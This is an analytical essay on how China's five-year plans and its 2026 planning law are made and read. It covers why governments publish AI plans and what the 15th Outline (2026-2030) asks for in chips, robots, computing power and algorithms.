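# Why states publish AI development plans, and how to read China's

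## How China's five-year plans are made and where AI appears in them

Many governments publish plans for artificial intelligence (AI) that set out which research they will fund, where they want people and firms to use AI, and what rules they intend to write. China puts its aims into its national five-year plan and the many documents that ministries, provinces and cities issue under it. These documents differ greatly in authority, from the national plan, which commits the whole government, to a city's plan, which commits only that city. So it helps to know who wrote a document and whom they can give orders to before interpreting it.

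China has had five-year plans since 1953. The early ones followed the Soviet example and set production quotas for a state-owned economy. The current plan, the 15th, covers 2026 to 2030. It combines goals, numerical targets, construction projects and statements of direction for an economy in which private companies do much of the AI work. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford University collection of specialists' comments, calls it a "central orienting document" for Chinese policy. The collection also notes that this is the first five-year plan since today's kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

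The Communist Party's Central Committee, a body of about 200 full members, sets the direction for each five-year plan. The State Council is China's cabinet, headed by the premier. Under it, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, coordinates the plan. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) plans for manufacturing, electronics and telecoms, so it handles a good deal of AI policy. The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, has nearly 3,000 delegates and meets in full once a year, in March.

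### One plan, from first studies to final evaluation

On 12 March 2026 the NPC approved the 15th five-year plan and adopted a National Development Planning Law, which turns the customary way of making such plans into statute. The law's 38 articles, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed in full, are the easiest guide to the steps, although officials finished drafting the 15th plan before the law existed.

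Officials begin by studying the large problems of the coming period, and on major questions they must ask specialists to test the proposals and write up the results. Ministries consider their own fields at the same time. In September 2025, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, chaired a meeting on drafting in the north-eastern city of Shenyang (Cheng, 2025, *China to boost AI, robotics, and ICT in 15th Five-Year Plan*). The authorities also ran a month-long online consultation that year, which drew more than 3.11 million responses, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). Officials called the responses valuable, but reports by Xinhua, the state news agency, give no example of a passage that the responses changed.

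The most important step came in October 2025, when the Central Committee adopted its Recommendations for the plan. Article 7 of the law requires the State Council to organise the drafting on the basis of the Recommendations and the Party leadership's other decisions, and the opening sentence of the Chinese government's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* cites the Recommendations as its basis. They also give observers abroad a preview about five months before the plan itself.

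The NDRC then writes the draft with other ministries. The draft goes first to the Party leadership and the State Council, then to the legislature, where the Financial and Economic Affairs Committee holds a preliminary review before the March session. At the session, each delegation examines the text and the full congress votes on it. The resulting document, called the Outline, is 181 pages long in English translation.

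The Outline passed with 2,758 votes in favor, one against and two abstentions, according to Changhao (2026), who compiled the results for the website NPC Observer. This tally reveals little about disagreement over the plan. Delegates do get some wording changed, and during the same session they obtained 17 amendments to the planning law, eight of them substantive. But any real argument over the plan's priorities took place earlier, among ministries and inside the Party, and left few public traces.

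After the plan is approved, the NDRC drafts a document on carrying it out, and every region and department works out its own measures. The government must then evaluate the plan twice. The mid-term evaluation will presumably come in 2028, though the law sets no year. The State Council submits it to the NPC's Standing Committee, the smaller body that acts between the annual sessions, and must answer the committee's comments in writing. The final evaluation goes to the full NPC together with the draft of the next plan, in March 2031 if the usual schedule is kept.

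Both evaluations need the Party leadership's consent before legislators see them, and under Article 32 the NDRC, which coordinates the drafting, also runs them. The government is therefore assessing its own work, which is a reason to treat the results with caution. The Outline's first chapter reports that China accomplished the main objectives of the previous plan "with success".

### What the planning law fixes, and how people read it

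The law sets the order of the steps in making a plan and what every plan must contain, including an analysis of conditions, goals, indicators, major projects and the means of carrying them out. It places the national plan above all others. Once the NPC has approved a plan, changing it takes a proposal from the State Council, the agreement of the Party leadership and a vote of the NPC Standing Committee. Central government money must go first to the plan's major tasks and projects. Progress on the plan is also an "important reference" in judging whether regions and departments have done their duty.

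Little of this is new. In *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, the official explanation that the legislature heard on 5 March, Li (2026) presents the bill as proven practice put into legal form. Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, was a little franker in an earlier speech in the same gazette. He told legislators in April 2025 that the old system had problems, including plan targets that did not fit the policy tools meant to achieve them.

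Chinese commentary mostly treats the law as a gain in legal certainty. Tong Weidong, an official in the legislature's law office, told the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) that it would secure the continuity and stability of plans. Fang Chuanglin, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told China City News (2026) that planning had long lacked a law of its own. *Two Sessions* (2026), by the consultancy China Policy, interprets the same provisions as a centralisation of power, because ministries and local governments lose the freedom to adjust a plan when a new leader arrives or wants a showpiece project.

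Both views are probably right, since a rule that stops a mayor from rewriting a plan gives investors some certainty and gives Beijing more control over the mayor. The last round of edits to the law put more emphasis on control. Wei (2026), in *Law on National Development Plans*, compares the three drafts with the adopted text and finds two additions that appear only in the adopted text. One requires provinces to send their draft plans to the NDRC, to bring them into line with the national plan. The other lists the centralised, unified leadership of the Party centre among the principles of planning.

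Article 35 of the law concerns officials who abuse their power, neglect their duties or otherwise break the law in planning work. Neglect might cover a flat refusal to act, but the article sets no penalty for missing a target. China Policy's analysts therefore go too far when they write that failure to carry out a plan now brings legal penalties. They are more convincing on the law's gaps: planning and budgeting are still poorly connected, departments have no settled procedure for resolving conflicts with one another, and the standards for punishing unauthorised changes to a plan remain vague.

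*New law signals reduced public oversight of five-year plan implementation* (2026), a 17 March note by the consultancy Trivium China, gives a less favourable reading in its title. That reading is most likely based on the wording of Article 30, which covers the mid-term evaluation. The drafts of September and December 2025 required the government to publish the evaluation, along with the Standing Committee's comments and the State Council's reply. The adopted law requires the government to do so "in an appropriate manner" and to accept supervision by society. The legislature's committee, however, said it changed the article in response to delegates who wanted stronger public supervision.

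Both sides can cite the text. The new phrase gives officials room to publish the mid-term evaluation late or only in summary, which the second and third drafts did not. The adopted law also drops an explanation of how officials compiled the draft plan from the list of papers that legislators must receive. But the first draft, from April 2025, did not require officials to publish the evaluation at all, so the law is weaker on openness than its second and third drafts and stronger than its first. The government's actual mid-term release will be better evidence of openness than the law's wording.

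### Which document can order what

The Outline is the highest-ranking plan. Ministries and local governments must make their own plans and policies consistent with it, and it has priority for central funds, though money is still appropriated through the annual budget. It does not direct companies the way it directs officials. In its last chapter, the Chinese government promises to assign the binding targets to responsible authorities, but for industrial development targets it promises only favourable policies.

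State Council Opinions come next in practice. Despite the name, an Opinion of this sort is an instruction from the cabinet to the ministries and provincial governments below it. The main one for AI dates from August 2025 and sets out AI Plus, the programme to spread AI through research, industry, consumption, public services and government. The planning law has no article on Opinions. Their force comes from the State Council's position at the head of the administration, so it can use them to set ministries to work on a subject without waiting for the next five-year plan, but it cannot use them to amend the Outline.

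A lower-ranking document sometimes comes before the higher-ranking one instead of elaborating on it. The AI Plus Opinions came out seven months before the Outline, which took up the programme and called for its full implementation. The cabinet had already launched the programme, and the five-year plan gave it a higher standing and a longer life.

Thematic plans cover one sector or subject. A ministry usually leads and others sign. In September 2026, for example, MIIT and eight other departments issued a plan for connected electric vehicles. Yicai's *智能网联新能源汽车产业发展“十五五”规划* (2026) reports that the plan calls for AI throughout the industry, from research to after-sales service. Ministries hold equal rank and can't give each other orders, so a plan that needs action from schools, state-owned firms and data regulators has to be signed by all the bodies responsible. Ministries also issue their own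 Opinions, which have less authority than the State Council's. Eight bodies, including the NDRC, the internet regulator and the education ministry, issued MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which applies AI Plus to factories.

Provinces and cities also write five-year outlines, and often thematic plans under them. A province sends its draft outline to the NDRC, then files the final version there once the provincial legislature has approved it. Local governments have some freedom within those limits, since the law requires them to suit their plans to local conditions. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) is a five-year plan wholly about AI for a south-western municipality that ranks as a province. Its cover notice is addressed to the municipality's districts, counties and departments, which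 have to act on the plan, but it does not bind anyone in Beijing or Shanghai.

Every March, the premier delivers the government work report, which names the year's priorities, and the NDRC presents the annual development plan, which turns the Outline's main indicators into yearly targets under Article 23. The work report is a good place to spot new language. According to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026), the 2026 report was the first to propose "a new form of the intelligent economy". But a phrase in a work report applies only to that year unless later documents repeat it, and neither the report nor the annual plan can change a five-year target.

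None of these documents, from the Outline down, can by itself make a company pay a fine. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules can create penalties. When the authorities wanted to bind AI chatbot providers in 2023, they issued formal measures for generative AI services. Plans influence companies more indirectly, through the officials who hand out money, land, permits and contracts.

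The system also produces too many plans, by the government's own account. The Fujian Provincial Department of Finance's *《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法》解读* (2026), a guide to the law for finance officials, describes plans that overlap, are poor in quality and burden the lowest levels of government. These problems led to a late addition to the law, under which the state coordinates planning at all levels. Readers can therefore infer little from the mere fact that a city has an AI plan.

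### Where AI appears

AI appears mainly in Part Four of the Outline, on "Digital China". Its three chapters cover the supply of computing power, algorithms and data; the use of digital and intelligent technology across the economy and society; and the conditions for healthy development of the field. According to China Electronics News (2026), the instruction to "deepen and expand AI Plus" was first used at the Party's annual economic conference in December 2025. It was repeated in the government work report in March 2026 and appeared at the start of Part Four the same month.

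No national five-year plan devoted to AI alone had come to light by early December 2026, though many other subjects have one. Ren and Wu's October survey of the national thematic plans for Xinhua, *重点突破 多个“首部”“首次”布局发展新方向* (2026), lists fields that have just received their first plan, or their first under a new name. These include urban renewal, disease control, tourism and connected electric vehicles, but not AI. Officials have not suggested that an AI plan is coming either. When a vice-minister of MIIT briefed the press in August, he announced a coming plan for small and medium-sized firms and, according to China Securities Journal's *工信部：推动人工智能基金汇聚金融“活水* (2026), discussed AI under the "AI + Manufacturing" initiative. In November, NDRC officials spoke of deepening AI Plus through 2030, as China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports. Chongqing's planners cite unspecified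 "relevant" national plans and their own municipal outline as their basis, although a national AI plan would have been the obvious one to name if it existed.

A five-year AI plan could still be in drafting, or the government could have chosen not to publish it. China does have a national plan for AI, the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017, which sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 but does not follow the five-year cycle. With that plan and the AI Plus Opinions in place, the planners may have seen no need for a third national document, though no official seems to have given this as the reason.

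The main documents, by date:

- **May 2016:** The NDRC, MIIT and two other bodies issued a three-year action plan for AI, as part of a programme called Internet Plus.
- **July 2017:** The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.
- **December 2017:** MIIT followed with a three-year action plan for the AI industry, for 2018 to 2020.
- **March 2021:** The NPC approved the Outline of the 14th Five-Year Plan, with AI first on its list of frontier technologies.
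- **March 2024:** The premier announced AI Plus in the government work report.
- **August 2025:** The State Council issued its Opinions on AI Plus.
- **October 2025:** The Central Committee adopted its Recommendations for the 15th plan.
- **December 2025:** MIIT and seven other bodies completed the "AI + Manufacturing" Opinions, which they published on 7 January 2026.
- **12 March 2026:** The NPC approved the Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan.
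- **17 July 2026:** The NDRC and other departments released an action plan on international AI cooperation, the subject of Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026).
- **31 July 2026:** Chongqing issued its AI plan for 2026 to 2030.
- **September 2026:** MIIT and eight other departments issued the connected-vehicle plan. The same month brought a plan for electronics manufacturing from two departments, which China News Service's *两部门印发《电子信息制造业发展“十五五”规划》* (2026) announced.

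## Why a government publishes its AI plan

China's leaders publish the Outline, issue an English translation and have state media promote it. They could instead keep it internal, as they do with many other documents, and show it only to the officials who have to carry it out. That would give rivals nothing to study. Their reason for publishing affects how to interpret the text, because a target meant to motivate provincial officials is evidence of something different from one meant to please investors.

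### Coordinating officials

The best-supported explanation is that central leaders need to coordinate a very large administration. *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012* (Heilmann and Melton, 2013) argues against scholars who dismissed the plans as futile attempts to rein in an economy of markets and local decisions. The Chinese version of the article describes how Beijing gave powers to local governments in the 1980s to encourage initiative, which weakened its own control of the economy. From 1993, leaders rebuilt the planning system to recover some of that control while leaving room for markets. Planners set priorities and steer scarce resources towards them, and the Party links the plan's goals to its assessment of officials.

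These reasons explain planning better than publication, since Beijing could coordinate its officials by internal circular. But Heilmann and Melton also mention a principle Wen Jiabao introduced after becoming premier in 2003, that projects without a plan behind them would not be approved. A county that wants a computing centre must then be able to cite a plan, and the bank, the grid company and the land office must be able to check the citation. An internal circular reaches only its distribution list. When a plan is published, everyone also knows that the others have it, so a ministry can hold a province to the text and the province can quote it when asking for money.

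Chinese officials give much the same reason for planning. An article from the Party journal *Qiushi*, carried by China Daily (2025), credits the plans with securing the Central Committee's "centralized, unified leadership" and the joint action that large undertakings need. The form of the documents also fits this reason. The AI Plus Opinions, for example, are an instruction to ministries and provinces that sets adoption goals for 2027 and 2030.

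In *The Return of Planning in China* (2013), a reply to Heilmann and Melton, the economist Barry Naughton accepted most of this but wanted a clearer account of which instruments planners use and how those affect outcomes. He also warned that the revival of planning after 2003 may have distorted China's markets and lowered efficiency. So there is good evidence that leaders use plans to coordinate officials, but much less evidence that this coordination makes the economy work better.

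### Steering private investment

The Outline can change what private companies expect, though it can't compel them to act. Economists call this indicative planning, in which a government publishes its view of where the economy is heading and firms voluntarily adjust their investment to it. French planners practised a version after the Second World War, and the British economist James Meade worked out the theory.

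Meade started from the lack of markets for future goods and services. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a data centre that will open in 2029. Its profit depends on how many chips and how much electricity it can buy by then, and on how many competitors are building too. If firms could trade 2029 computing time today, they could learn a good deal about each other's intentions from the price, but hardly any such forward markets exist. A government can partly replace them by asking firms what they intend, checking whether their plans are compatible and publishing the result. Firms then waste less on duplicate capacity, and the chip maker and the power company are more likely to be ready when the data centre is. Supply and demand still set prices, and the state gives firms at most a small incentive through grants or concessions.

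China's plans only partly resemble this. Meade wanted firms to learn what the market would look like under several possible courses of outside events. The AI Plus Opinions set one adoption goal for each date, with no alternative if the United States tightens its chip controls. These goals are closer to aims than to forecasts, but investors can also use an aim if they believe the state will back it with money and permits. Beijing Review (2026), an official magazine, describes the arrangement as government guiding the market while the market keeps the decisive role in allocating resources.

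Some lenders seem to follow the plan. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the DigiChina collection, noted that major banks began to expand lending to technology firms around the time of the Outline's approval, some of them aiming for about 30% growth in loans to innovative companies. But the state controls China's largest banks, so this may reflect obedience more than a change in private expectations. Xinhua's *China approves 2026-2030 blueprint, maps out high-quality path toward modernization* (2026) quotes the head of DBS's China business calling the plan a "metronome" for the bank's strategy. The loans are better evidence than this remark, because a foreign banker has reason to be polite when talking to the state news agency.

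There is also evidence that steering has gone wrong. In the same DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China described how local governments raced to build data centres to hit digitalisation targets, often with little regard for power supply or demand. Meade expected a plan to prevent duplicate investment, but it can increase duplication when every locality learns from it which industry the centre favours.

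Some scholars think these plans influence more than investment. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) draws on Bareis and Katzenbach, who called national AI strategies "performative politics" because governments help bring about the version of AI they describe by assigning roles and making some risks more visible than others. This is plausible but hard to test, since a plan that shaped events would afterwards look the same as one that predicted them well.

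### Showing competence to the public

A government that announces goals and then reports meeting them looks more in control than one that only reports good news afterwards. This is a reason to publish a plan, and to set goals that planners expect to reach. China Policy counts 20 of 22 targets met under China's 11th five-year plan (2006 to 2010), 23 of 24 under the 12th and all 25 under the 13th. The last count is generous, because the 13th plan aimed for average growth above 6.5% a year and the pandemic pulled the average for 2016 to 2020 below 6%.

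Planners also set cautious targets where the country is doing very well. Jeremy Wallace, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told DigiChina that Chinese clean-energy plans tend to "under promise, over deliver". China added roughly 950 gigawatts of solar capacity from 2021 to 2025, far more than the 14th plan called for. Planners can't easily use one number both to look competent and to guide investors, because a target low enough to beat is a poor forecast.

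Few citizens will read a 181-page plan, so state media do most of the persuading. Xinhua released a cartoon video for the 13th plan. Douglas Bulloch, writing for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, described it as portraying a diligent, expert and public-spirited government, with a diplodocus representing economic growth. Xinhua posted the video on Twitter, which China blocks, so much of its audience must have been abroad.

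### Addressing foreign governments and firms

Foreigners are the obvious readers of the English translation. In its report on the Outline's approval, Xinhua contrasted the predictability of Chinese plans with "governments fixated on short electoral cycles" and quoted the chairperson of UBS Securities calling Chinese assets "a strategic must-have". This is a pitch to investors and trading partners who worry about sudden policy changes.

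The Outline's tone is not consistently reassuring, though, as it should be if drafters wrote it mainly for such people. Writing for DigiChina, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics highlighted its call to "storm heavily fortified positions", its talk of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", and its effort to secure AI inputs that do not depend on the United States. This language would not reassure an American chip supplier. The Outline is better understood as a domestic document that the government knows foreigners will read. The government has other documents for addressing foreigners directly.

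### Settling bargains among ministries

If projects need backing from a plan, each ministry has a strong reason to get its own programme into the text. The published plan then records which programmes were included. A ministry whose programme is in the plan can cite it for five years, and a rival can't quietly drop the programme.

*The Rise of Industrial Policy in China, 1978-2012* (Heilmann and Shih, 2013) found something like this at an earlier stage. Chinese officials learned about industrial policy partly from Japan, and competing political and administrative groups accepted the ideas that served their own bureaucratic interests. A plan made this way is likely to have long lists, few priorities among the items, and vague wording where ministries could not agree. The Outline has some of these features. It puts humanoid robots and other AI with a physical body in the same tier as quantum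 technology, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and nuclear fusion. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, observed in the DigiChina collection that the Outline promises companies more scientific data from state-funded projects without specifying who chooses the companies or how much data they get.

A long list of problems in a plan is only weak evidence that ministries compromised, because a large country has many problems and the list would be long even if the ministries agreed. To show that a given sentence was a compromise, a researcher would need the drafts and the objections to them, which the government doesn't release.

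### Do the plans follow the companies?

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that the plans change little, because officials write down what successful firms are already doing and take the credit. Generative AI, which produces text and images, became a major business after the 2021 Outline, and the planners promoted AI in the next one. Firms also influence the drafting. Semiconductor industry leaders published a paper just before the March 2026 legislative session, and Triolo found its approach reflected in the new Outline. Murphy noted that the Outline promises companies a larger role in national technology decisions.

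Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management used similar facts to argue, again in DigiChina, for a subtler kind of state influence. Zhipu AI adapted its large models to Chinese-made chips before the Outline was final. According to Sun, public-sector customers had in practice come to require this, so the company moved early to win their contracts. He sees DeepSeek's decision to release its models for anyone to download as a commercial bet that happened to suit the state.

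Neither case clearly shows whether the plan led companies or followed them. The United States put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, which would have pushed the company towards Chinese chips even without a plan. DeepSeek's best-known release came more than a year before the 2026 Outline endorsed open-source AI, but the 2021 Outline had already backed open-source communities, so the later endorsement may not have been simple ratification. The sceptic is probably right that companies mostly lead in choosing technology. The state has more influence over the terms on which firms compete, such as whose chips a public customer may buy.

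### Cheap talk and costly signals

Whatever the government's motives, an outsider has to decide which statements to believe. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that nobody can enforce. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such talk can convey. A sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects both. When their interests differ, the sender can credibly report only a range within which the truth lies.

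Suppose a ministry knows how strongly the state will support AI chips, on a scale from 0 to 1, and firms think every value equally likely. Firms want their investment to match the true figure, while the ministry wants them to invest 0.1 more. Each side loses more the further investment is from its preferred level. Firms can't trust an exact figure, because a ministry that knew the true figure was 0.5 would report 0.6.

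Firms can trust a less precise report that says only whether support will be below or above 0.3. If the ministry reports "below", they invest 0.15, the middle of that range. If it reports "above", they invest 0.65. A ministry whose figure is exactly 0.3 wants firms to invest 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so a ministry with a lower figure prefers to report "below" and one with a higher figure prefers to report "above". If the gap between the investment the ministry wants and the investment firms want grows from 0.1 to 0.25, firms can't learn anything from the ministry's reports.

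So a plan may be vague because readers wouldn't believe anything more precise, and not necessarily because the government was careless or indifferent. Beijing should also be able to be more precise with officials who share its aims than with foreign rivals who don't. But the model has a single receiver, while a published plan reaches officials, investors and rivals in the same words, so the analogy is only partial.

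To be believed about more than a range, a sender can make the statement expensive. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, separated two ways for a leader to do this. A leader can tie hands, by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish him for breaking, or sink costs, by paying at the outset, as when he mobilises troops. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either method, although he conceded that real leaders don't always behave this way. Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two more kinds of cost. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI, mostly to statements about military use, democratic values and the release of language models. They carry over to industrial plans reasonably well:

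- **Tied hands:** Binding indicators, the targets for which named authorities answer, come closest. They carry strict accountability, according to China Policy. An official's audience is his superiors, though, and they can forgive him quietly.
- **Sunk costs:** A finished computing cluster is a sunk cost. The sentence in the plan that calls for one is free.
- **Installment costs:** These fall due later, again and again. Since 1 January 2026, under a notice from the State Council's General Office, domestic products have had a 20% price advantage when public buyers compare bids. The state pays each time this leads it to pick a dearer or weaker Chinese product.
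- **Reducible costs:** The sender pays these at the start but may earn them back. A chip factory is an example, and weaker evidence of commitment than money that is simply gone, because a half-hearted government might also build one if it expected a profit.

Most of the Outline's statements on AI commit the state to little, because verbs such as "explore" and "support" don't bind anyone to an amount or a date. Such statements can still be informative when the writer and reader want similar things. A ministry may also have argued for months to include a paragraph that commits the state to nothing. In that case, the paragraph is decent evidence of who has influence in Beijing, but poor evidence of what the government will spend.

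### The price of publishing

Publishing a plan can hurt a government in ways it probably didn't intend. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan the State Council issued in May 2015, covered ten sectors and aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Foreign governments and business groups saw it as a programme for pushing their companies out of the Chinese market. The US Trade Representative relied on the plan in a March 2018 report on China's technology practices. That June the office announced tariffs aimed at industries that contributed to Made in China 2025 or benefited from it. The first, 25% on about $34 billion of goods, took effect in July.

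Li Keqiang, then premier, named the programme in every government work report from 2015 to 2018 but left it out in March 2019. It largely disappeared from official speech, though much of the policy behind it continued.

The plan gave China's critics a list of sectors with percentages and dates, in the Chinese government's own words. That isn't enough to say it caused the tariffs, because American complaints about subsidies and forced technology transfer were older, and Washington could have acted on those alone.

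The 2017 AI plan provoked a slower reaction. Its goal for 2030 was to make China a leading centre of AI innovation, and the Chinese word translated as "leading" can mean "major" or "primary". Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington audience that November that the Chinese government expected to catch up by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its final report, in 2021, cited China's ambition to lead the field as a reason for much higher American spending, so the plan had helped to mobilise a competitor.

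Chinese planners may have learned from this. Triolo observed in DigiChina that the new Outline focuses less on a single headline target for semiconductors and more on building up the whole chain of chips, software and data. Caution about foreign reaction would explain the change, but so would uncertainty about what Chinese chip makers can deliver.

The episode also changes how much an outsider can infer from a published plan. Since 2018 Beijing has known that publishing an ambition in a sensitive technology can bring tariffs or export controls. A government that means to go ahead gains much more from taking that risk than one that is bluffing, because its own officials and firms act on the text. So when the Outline still uses combative language about self-reliance (making key inputs without foreign suppliers), that is fairly good evidence that leaders mean it. Silence has become harder to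 interpret, because leaders now have a reason to pursue some goals without announcing them.

### A plan written for foreigners

The 17 July 2026 action plan on AI cooperation shows how differently the same government writes for readers abroad. The NDRC and other departments released it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The full Chinese text is short and has eight "actions" on subjects such as data, computing power, open-source software, training and safety. It contains no numerical targets or deadlines of its own and names no body that must carry it out. Its typical verbs are "jointly build" and "promote".

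The AI Plus Opinions open with a list of the authorities that must obey them. They refer to serving Chinese modernisation, whereas the cooperation plan refers to serving the United Nations' development goals and the global South. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) linked the plan to Xi Jinping's description of AI as an "international public good", and reported that officials issued it together with ten stories about Chinese AI projects abroad.

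Part of the vagueness is unavoidable, because the NDRC can't assign tasks to Kenya or Brazil. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably" the to-do list of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was created at the same time. The plan never mentions that organisation. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, since the previous year's conference had already produced a *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's foreign ministry published before the organisation existed. Trivium's guess is still reasonable, because a new organisation needs a programme.

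Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at MIIT, said in Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) that the release "sends three signals", among them that China treats AI as a global public good. These are hardly signals in Fearon's sense, because the government would lose little by dropping them. The plan's promise of affordable computing services for developing countries could become such a signal, because US export controls have left China short of advanced chips, and every processor that serves a ministry in Africa is one that a Chinese company can't use. Deliveries would be strong evidence of commitment, but the plan gives no quantity to check them against.

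Even this document may have had domestic uses. The AI Plus Opinions list global cooperation among their six priority fields, so the NDRC could report the July plan as a completed task. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that a separate plan on AI ethics was released at the same conference on the same day, under the joint guidance of MIIT. The eighth action in the NDRC's plan also covers ethics. Two overlapping plans for the same foreign readers are roughly what one would expect if each ministry wanted its own.

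## What the current plan asks for in AI

Since the Outline is mainly for Chinese officials, its AI passages amount to a list of tasks. For each task, it helps to ask how much the state would do itself. Officials might build something, buy it, fund it, permit it or write a standard for it, or they might only encourage others to do the work.

The English text can mislead readers about who will do the work, because Chinese plans leave the subject out of most sentences and a translator has to supply one. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a translation by a project on Chinese legal reform, has "We will develop high-performance AI chips". In the Chinese original, the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), the sentence is "develop high-performance AI chips", with no subject. Companies such as Huawei design the chips, and a reader has to look in other chapters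 for the state's share of the work.

### Research, chips and robots

Box 8, the Outline's list of frontier research, covers eight fields, starting with AI. The one-sentence AI entry calls for high-performance chips and a reliable software stack, the layers of code between a model and the chip it runs on. It also calls for new basic model architectures, algorithms that people can interpret and that can make decisions, and work on data governance and safety. It gives no budget, date or lead institution.

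The surrounding chapters give more detail about means. Chapter 8 directs officials to take "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI isn't on that list, although the Chinese wording leaves room for additions. It appears in the chapter's next section, under the milder heading of strategic frontiers. So the Outline's most forceful language covers what AI runs on, not the models themselves. That makes sense if the planners worry mainly about what foreigners can withhold, since China already makes competitive models.

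For the hardest research problems, the Outline favours publishing a problem and letting any capable team bid to solve it, or setting several teams to work on the same problem and comparing their results. Ministries may also try paying prizes or subsidies only after a team produces a result, which leaves the team with the risk of failure. Chapter 10 adds a larger tax deduction for companies' research spending and more government purchases of products developed in China. Chapter 11 calls for an exceptional expansion of university programmes in AI and integrated circuits. The state can act on this directly because the education ministry controls which degrees universities offer.

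Chapter 5 and its Box 3 deal with chips as an industry. Box 3 asks manufacturers to refine mature processes, the older technology used to make chips for cars and appliances, and to improve the advanced processes that AI processors need. It also lists computing inside memory chips, stacking circuits in layers and combining electronics with optics. All three can raise performance without smaller transistors, which is attractive to China because it can't buy the best chip-making machines. Box 3 doesn't say what the state would do to support any of this, so the funding methods in Chapters 8 and 10 are the best guide to that.

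The same box covers embodied AI, which controls a robot or other physical body. A language model can learn from text on the internet, but there is no comparable store of data on how to grip a cup or climb a ladder. The box therefore calls for a coordinated set of training grounds, where robots can practise and produce such data, combined with training in simulation. It also calls for models that combine a "cerebrum", which plans a task, with a "cerebellum", which controls balance and movement. The state's clearest job in embodied AI is planning the training grounds. In Chapter 5, the state also promises a way to share investors' risks in industries of the future, and trial rules that let companies test products under supervision.

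Chinese robot makers start from a good position. Their share of domestic sales grew from 47% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, according to *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (Gruzer, 2026). But these sales are of industrial robots in sectors such as electronics and machinery, and are only modest evidence that humanoid robots will sell.

### Computing power, algorithms and data

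Chapter 12 begins with computing power, and much of the chapter concerns where data centres go and how fully their owners use them. Under the East Data, West Computing programme, companies and governments build data centres in western China, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve the crowded coast. Distant data centres work well for training models, but self-driving cars require immediate responses. The Outline therefore calls for faster construction at the national hubs and supports only moderate additions in other regions, for uses that require a fast response. Limiting those additions is sensible, given how eagerly local governments have built data centres.

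Box 7 adds a national computing network. The state would build a platform that monitors data centres and schedules work among them, and would write the standards for pooling and connecting their processors. A company in a busy city could then run its job on idle machines a thousand kilometres away. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer interpreted this as a response to American export controls, since a country short of advanced chips has to get more out of the ones it has. She also pointed to the Outline's support for public cloud services. By one Chinese think tank's figures, cloud utilisation is about 28% in China and 60% in the United States, partly because state firms and agencies prefer their own small data centres.

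Schaefer argued that the state can directly cut waste in computing but can do little more to speed up advanced chipmaking, which is now an engineering problem. Chapter 8 evidently reflects more faith in the state's influence over chips. She is probably right about waste, though a scheduling platform can't do much if data centres use incompatible chips. This may be why the Outline pairs the network with standards and a domestic ecosystem of hardware and software.

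The Outline commits the state only to studying whether to build very large AI computing clusters. The Chinese verb for this, *lunzheng*, also appears in the entries for dams on the Nu River, which officials have argued over since the early 2000s, and for a lunar research station that China is actively preparing. A project described with this verb may go ahead soon or stall for decades. The earlier AI Plus Opinions, by contrast, called for faster breakthroughs in the underlying technology. Planners may want to develop the technology now and decide later whether to build the clusters.

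Elsewhere in the chapter, the state is more a customer than a builder. Companies are to build and run computing facilities on market terms, while the Outline supports government purchases of computing services and the leasing of processors, which lets users rent machine time instead of buying chips. Charles Sun noted in the same collection that Alibaba Cloud has already shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips and built clusters of domestic chips for more than 400 clients. Box 7 sets quantities for some other infrastructure, including 500,000 advanced 5G base stations, but not for computing power. Officials could therefore satisfy the computing passages with very different amounts of construction.

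On algorithms, the Outline mostly offers encouragement. It promotes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), models that handle images and sound as well as text, and groups of machines that work together. It also mentions exploring a path to AGI. The Outline calls for companies to design models, chips, cloud services and applications to fit one another. For instance, an engineer might train a model in a number format that a Chinese chip handles well. The most definite public task is to establish a system for evaluating what models can do.

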